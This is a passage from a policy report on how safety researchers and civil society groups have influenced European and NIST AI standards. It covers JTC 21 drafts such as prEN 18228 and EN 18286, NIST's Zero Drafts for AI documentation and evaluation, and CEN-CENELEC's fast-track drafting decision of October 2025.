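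A safety organisation could copy this model. One person in each of eight countries can ask the national mirror committee to submit the same well-argued comment, whereas nine people in a single working group have to reach agreement with its other members. ANEC has not shown that this approach changed a standard. The first thing to check would be how many of the nine joined a committee and stayed.

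On 22 April 2025, the editors of prEN 18228 presented its structure to selected civil society organisations at an online workshop, where they took questions and heard the groups' views. The committee draft had gone to ballot by the plenary in mid-May, so the editors had at most about three weeks to act on what they heard. Participants who wanted to pursue a point further had to go through a national body or another member of the committee.

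ETUC reported that the draft quality management standard failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 because too few countries voted for it and those countries represented too small a share of the population. The failed vote gave members with seats a second chance to argue for changes, and the working group scheduled five days in London in March to go through requests for reconsideration. The standard was published in July. ETUC and ANEC both worked on it, but neither has identified a change it obtained between the vote and publication.

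### StandICT fellows and interview studies

StandICT, the EU fellowship programme, publishes short reports on its fellows' work. Its *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* lists two fellows on the risk management draft, Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, and calls both "convenor". Small Business Standards convenes the working group, so the label may be the nearest option on a form rather than their actual role.

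Reports by three other fellows describe the purpose of their work more than its results:

- In StandICT.eu's *Bruno Banelli*, the entry under "contribution impact" for a Croatian expert is "New standard development", followed by the name of the risk management draft.
- In StandICT.eu's *James Davenport*, the entry on social impact explains why AI needs better cybersecurity standards.
- An expert on both subjects told StandICT.eu that standards should be practical for small firms.

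None of these statements identifies a clause that the fellow wrote or changed. Three reports are also a tiny sample from a programme that has funded more than 900 experts. The fellows may have achieved much more than they say, since confidentiality prevents them from quoting drafts and they wrote partly to satisfy a funder. StandICT could get better evidence by asking each fellow again after the standard is published, when they could point to a clause and any earlier paper of theirs that it resembles.

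People interviewed by independent researchers have less incentive to impress a funder. Hennessy and Mügge based *European standardization in flux* (2026) on documents, observation, ten research interviews, and conversations with Brussels policymakers and lobbyists. Most of the people they spoke to would talk freely only off the record, so readers cannot check who said what or tell how many had drafted a standard.

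Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission had, by its own admission, intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree. Its officials took an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Members with seats can therefore hear the officials' objections early and rewrite a proposal before the formal assessment, an advantage that minutes and membership lists do not show. An official's comment may also have shaped a clause more than the expert named on the proposal did.

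The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed standards experts and civil society groups about the AI Act. It concluded that lawmakers were relying on technical standards to settle questions that the standards were unlikely to resolve. A safety researcher who joins the standards work to argue over how much risk society should accept may be disappointed, because the risk management draft leaves the acceptable level to each provider.

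The largest sample comes from JTC 21's own 2025 questionnaire, which 146 of 195 eligible participants (about 75%) answered, according to ETUC's February newsletter. The newsletter links to a public summary. ETUC cautions that the sample may still be unrepresentative. The questionnaire was not designed to measure whether anyone had changed a standard.

### Steady presence compared with reusable material

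The case for steady presence rests mainly on Gealy's three posts and on the way JTC 21 resolves comments. Publishing a paper would not have given SaferAI an editor's role or the right to challenge an answer to a comment. Sebastian Hallensleben, who has chaired JTC 21, offers a further reason in slides for a Danish event, which describe consensus among all relevant stakeholders as an invisible product of standards work, alongside the documents (Hallensleben, 2025). People who attend for years learn which objections their colleagues will drop, and they can negotiate with those colleagues, which researchers cannot do just by publishing a catalogue.

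However, having a safety specialist among the project's leaders did not stop the group from postponing the contributions to the risk catalogue when time ran short. ETUC's experience also suggests that an organisation can attend for years with few identifiable results.

Published material has had clearer success at NIST, which used attack techniques from outside papers and wording from the Berkeley group's letters. The European and international cases show nothing comparable, perhaps because drafters there don't use such material or don't credit it. The working groups do want contributions. In September 2025, ETUC reported that the group on datasets had recently assessed submissions on data poisoning, among other subjects, and three months later the group was asking for more. A researcher with a page of usable text on a subject like this could have helped then, if a member had submitted it.

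Nobody has published how many hours each approach takes, so the two can only be compared roughly. If a committee seat takes four hours a week, 45 weeks a year, for three years, it takes 540 hours in total. If turning finished research into a reusable procedure takes 60 hours, the seat has to achieve nine times as much to be as worthwhile per hour. An editor who works on every clause of a long standard might manage that, but an ordinary member who attends most meetings and wins one small amendment probably would not.

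Unreported failures make both approaches look better than they are. If fifty researchers send material to working groups and two see it used, those two will write about it and most of the others will not. People who give up a seat after a year rarely write about it either. The reported successes are therefore weak evidence of a newcomer's chances. The AI Standards Lab's catalogue, which JTC 21 is not known to have used, may be closer to the typical result than SaferAI's posts are.

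The cases support dividing the work between a few people with long-term funding, who hold committee seats, and other researchers, who supply short, tested procedures when a draft needs them. TS 42119-8 is a good place for model evaluation researchers to try this because its editor comes from a safety organisation.

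## Two changes of procedure and their results: NIST Zero Drafts and the faster European process

NIST and the European standards organisations both changed how they draft AI standards in 2025. NIST began asking the public to help write standards before any committee had started on them. CEN and CENELEC handed the most delayed AI Act drafts to a small group of experts and allowed publication without a final vote. If procedure matters, NIST's change should let more people shape a text, and the European change should let fewer do so. Nobody wrote the same standard under the old rules for comparison, so differences in subject, staff or deadlines could explain much of what followed.

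### NIST's Zero Drafts pilot

NIST launched the Zero Drafts project in March 2025, after hearing repeatedly that AI standards take too long and need a wider range of experts. NIST staff gather public input, draft as complete a standard as they can, and submit it to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST first offered four topics. After public input it chose two: documentation of datasets and models, and testing and evaluation. It set aside a map of terms for AI system designs and a project on technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarking. Overlap with existing standards projects also affected how staff defined the topics.

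According to Dunietz's slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, people can send input by email, through the NIST AI Consortium, through a coordination working group on AI standards, or at listening sessions hosted by outside organisations. The hosted sessions are the most unusual of these routes. NIST chose the participants for its April 2026 sessions on AI adoption, but a safety organisation hosting a Zero Drafts session could invite ten evaluation researchers and ask NIST to listen.

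### From outline to draft

The planned documentation standard would give providers a common template for what they publish about a dataset or model, such as its intended use, training and test results. NIST published an *Extended Outline* (2025) for the standard in September 2025 and took comments until 17 October. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) expanded the outline into a full draft in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September.

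| Point | Outline, September 2025 | Draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the templates | Recommended | Necessary for anyone who claims to follow the standard |
| Fields to fill in | All of them | One in each template; the others are recommended or optional |
| Dataset template | Six fields | Seven, with governance added |
| Versions for particular sectors or risks | A passing mention of "profiles" | A full clause on profiles, and two default ones |
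| Evaluation by outside parties | No field | An optional field in the default model profile |
| Documentation of whole AI systems | Left out | Still left out |

The draft has stricter rules about form than the outline but looser rules about content. Providers only have to fill in the field that identifies the dataset or model. A developer could conform to the basic template by publishing a page that names a model without saying anything about how it was tested.

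The default profiles are more detailed versions of the templates, meant to suit most providers. Under the dataset profile, a provider must publish a risk analysis if public reports have traced harm to that dataset or to similar ones. The model profile only recommends a risk analysis for a model with the same history, and it only recommends the field on evaluation. A safety researcher could reasonably have asked NIST why model providers face weaker requirements.

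The outline's detailed model template had a blank row for further testing fields, and NIST asked reviewers to suggest some. The draft's model profile adds fields for evaluation methods, third-party evaluation and the reliability of results. Providers can use the reliability field to report confidence intervals, which the outline had mentioned under a broader heading. Reviewers may well have proposed some of these fields, but they are standard ideas in evaluation, so NIST staff could have added them unprompted.

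The clause on profiles could be useful to safety researchers even if NIST never adopts their comments. Anyone may write a profile for a particular sector, technology or level of risk. A profile can make an optional field required, but cannot weaken the basic template. A safety organisation could therefore write a profile for frontier models that requires a risk analysis and third-party evaluation, and invite developers to claim conformity with it. Developers would be free to ignore it, so it would help to find one or two willing to try it first. NIST wants to hear about such trials, even after it finishes the zero draft.

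### What NIST did with the comments

NIST has not said which comments led to which changes. Amironesei and Dunietz write that "extensive stakeholder input" informed the default profiles, and that readers asked for concrete examples, which the draft does not yet include. They also advise organisations that publish documentation to consider explaining what feedback they received and how they acted on it, because this can increase trust. If NIST did the same, its pilot would be much easier to assess.

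Three responses to the outline illustrate the difficulty:

- BSA (2025), a trade association of software companies, wanted a tiered approach to documentation and more protection for proprietary information. The split into required, recommended and optional fields looks like a response, but NIST had already asked reviewers which fields to require. The outline also already told providers to leave out proprietary information.
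- The Center for Democracy & Technology asked for clearer guidance on data governance and on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The dataset template gained a governance field. However, the model template already had one, and NIST wanted the two to match.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the zero-draft process as thoughtful and inclusive, which shows that a large business group was comfortable with it but not that it changed the text.

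NIST explained that it still leaves out whole systems because it considers documentation practice at that level immature and sees too little literature to build a standard on. This matters for safety because the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes safeguards such as separate classifiers that block dangerous outputs. NIST says it has found no principled way to include some of these components without including entire systems, and it asked reviewers for one. Someone who publishes a tested method for documenting safeguards would answer NIST's stated objection, which is likely to work better than repeating the request.

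The pilot was supposed to bring in people who do not normally write standards. These three organisations are all experienced at lobbying in Washington, and the Center for Democracy & Technology had commented on NIST's AI guidance before. Their responses don't show that newcomers took part, but three are too few to rule it out. We should learn more from the final version, where NIST may acknowledge significant contributions and plans to add the bibliography, which is still blank.

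### The handover to SC 42

NIST plans to give the finished document to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. The document would become a new SC 42 project only if INCITS/AI proposed it and SC 42's member countries accepted it.

If the project goes ahead, SC 42 can change anything in the text. Its experts could soften "shall" to "should", bring whole systems into the scope or delete the clause on profiles. NIST expects zero drafts to change during formal standardisation. In the 2025 outline, NIST said it would have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body. By July 2026, it expected to "contribute heavily" while remaining "just one voice among many".

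A finished draft still gives its authors an advantage. Dunietz's slides describe NIST submitting the text "at an advanced stage", so the SC 42 working group would start with NIST's structure, definitions and fields. Researchers who got a field into the zero draft would then only have to persuade the group to keep it.

The zero draft should also make influence easier to trace than is usual in SC 42. NIST says submissions will become part of the public record, and the zero draft is free. If a distinctive test from a researcher's comment appeared in the zero draft and then in the published standard, outsiders could trace most of its path without seeing confidential working drafts.

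It is too early to say whether the pilot saves time. NIST took 16 months from the launch to produce a first full draft, and it says only that the next revision may be the final one. SC 42 normally allows a project up to 36 months. The pilot will save time only if NIST's groundwork shortens SC 42's part by more than NIST's part added.

The comment deadline has passed, but NIST may still use late comments when it contributes to the formal standard, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Researchers who missed it can still write to NIST, and should also contact INCITS/AI or their own national body before SC 42 votes on the project.

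### The slower draft on testing and evaluation

The other zero draft, for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), is closer to most safety research but has made less progress. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for it was open for comment until 12 September 2025, five weeks before the deadline for the documentation outline. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline.

Both projects used the same procedure, so procedure alone cannot explain the difference in speed. A likelier explanation is that experts agree less about how to test AI than about what to document about it. NIST staff say in the outline that methods are changing too quickly for a detailed technical standard. They plan a general framework instead, with current methods summarised in an appendix.

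A researcher with a new evaluation method should therefore not expect this standard to require it. The main text has more room for conceptual work. In the outline, NIST treats evaluation as the umbrella term and testing as one way of doing it. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A coding agent could pass verification but fail validation if its specification didn't forbid deleting a customer's files. NIST also plans to cover the limits of evaluation, including results that show only how likely a behaviour is, and it asked reviewers to suggest academic papers to cite.

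NIST has a separate draft with a similar name, AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's needs. Comments closed on 6 October. The announcement does not mention handing the draft over to SC 42, so commenting on AI 200-2 is not a substitute for commenting on the zero draft.

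### The European decision of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed measures to make the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary.

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry. The boards also decided that a standard with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

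CEN and CENELEC justified the decision by saying that companies urgently needed standards to help them apply the Act. When the boards met, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in less than ten months. CEN and CENELEC also argued that the process remained open because working groups would still see each draft and anyone could still comment through a national body. They said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, which include ETUC and ANEC, but did not say whether those organisations agreed.

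Committee members outside the small group have good grounds to object. They would normally help write each clause, but under the new procedure they mostly respond to a text whose structure others have settled. Choosing experts who are already active also favours employers that can pay someone to attend every meeting. A safety researcher who had attended regularly for two years might be picked, but one who joined that autumn almost certainly would not be.

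Postponing the comments is harder to defend than using a small group. EN 18286 took two years to get from project approval to citation in the Official Journal. If a second edition took as long, a company could follow a standard with a known flaw for two years and still have the presumption of conformity. There is also less reason to hurry now that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

The measures have not produced the full set of standards on time. This is weak evidence against small drafting groups, since the boards chose the six drafts because they were already late, and they might be even later without the group.

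### EN 18286 from proposal to citation

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was nearly ready for enquiry when the boards met, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the small drafting group. It is a better test of the option to skip the final vote.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Approval of the new work item |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens |
| 22 January 2026 | Enquiry closes, and the draft fails the vote |
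| March 2026 | Working group schedules five days in London on requests for reconsideration |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation takes effect |

Smith gives the dates up to the end of the enquiry, iTeh Standards gives the date the formal vote closed, and Digital Policy Alert gives the dates of adoption and citation. ETUC's newsletter reports the London meeting and the result of the enquiry.

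EN 18286 therefore had a final vote. The boards' decision allowed JTC 21 to skip this vote only after a positive enquiry, and the enquiry vote had failed. Even before the enquiry ended, Smith had expected a formal vote. The iTeh record doesn't show how countries voted in June, but the standard's adoption a month later implies that the vote passed.

If the draft had passed in January, CEN and CENELEC could have published the standard without changing it in response to any of the 1,288 enquiry comments. Because it failed, those comments still mattered. The failure also caused less delay than the boards might have feared. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard less than six months after the enquiry closed and well before their own deadline, so at least for this standard, they had time to deal with comments and hold a vote.

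### Whether the text changed after the enquiry

The text very probably changed, because the working group had to win over enough countries to reverse a failed vote.

The catalogue contains only a hint of what they were. The enquiry draft's scope covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The later iTeh Standards record drops "improvement" and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that provide high-risk AI systems. The French title also differs. But a catalogue summary can come from an earlier stage of a project than the draft it accompanies, so these differences do not prove that the working group changed the scope after the enquiry.

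A researcher could learn more by comparing the free opening pages of the draft with those of the final version, if a seller offers them. The draft's contents list includes a clause on environmental sustainability and an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. Its drafters also used ISO's definition of "interested party" and added a note that the term includes people affected by an AI system. If any of this is missing from the final version or has moved, the change was made after the enquiry opened. Linking that change to a particular comment would still require the confidential comment file.

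The draft also shows a drawback of finishing one standard before the others. Its introduction refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard, prEN 18228, for more on fundamental rights. That standard was then a working draft, and JTC 21 was still developing it when EN 18286 came out. If the published text keeps the reference, its users depend on an annex that JTC 21 can still change or remove.

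### Commenting when the final vote may not happen

The option to skip the final vote makes the enquiry vote more important. A failed vote forces the working group to revise the text, so a national body that wants a correction in the first edition has a reason to vote no, even if it likes most of the draft. CEN and CENELEC presumably did not intend this, and there is no public evidence that any country voted against EN 18286 for this reason.

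Researchers who comment on the remaining AI Act drafts should ask their mirror committee whether it will forward the comment and how it plans to vote. If the flaw is serious, they can argue for a negative vote. A smaller improvement, such as clearer wording in a test report, doesn't justify opposing the whole standard, so it makes more sense to prepare that comment for the next version.

The risk management and cybersecurity drafts are already past this point, since their usual voting period ended on 30 July 2026. Anyone who commented on either draft can ask their national body whether it passed and whether a formal vote will follow. If JTC 21 skips that vote, they can resubmit their comment when work on the second edition begins.
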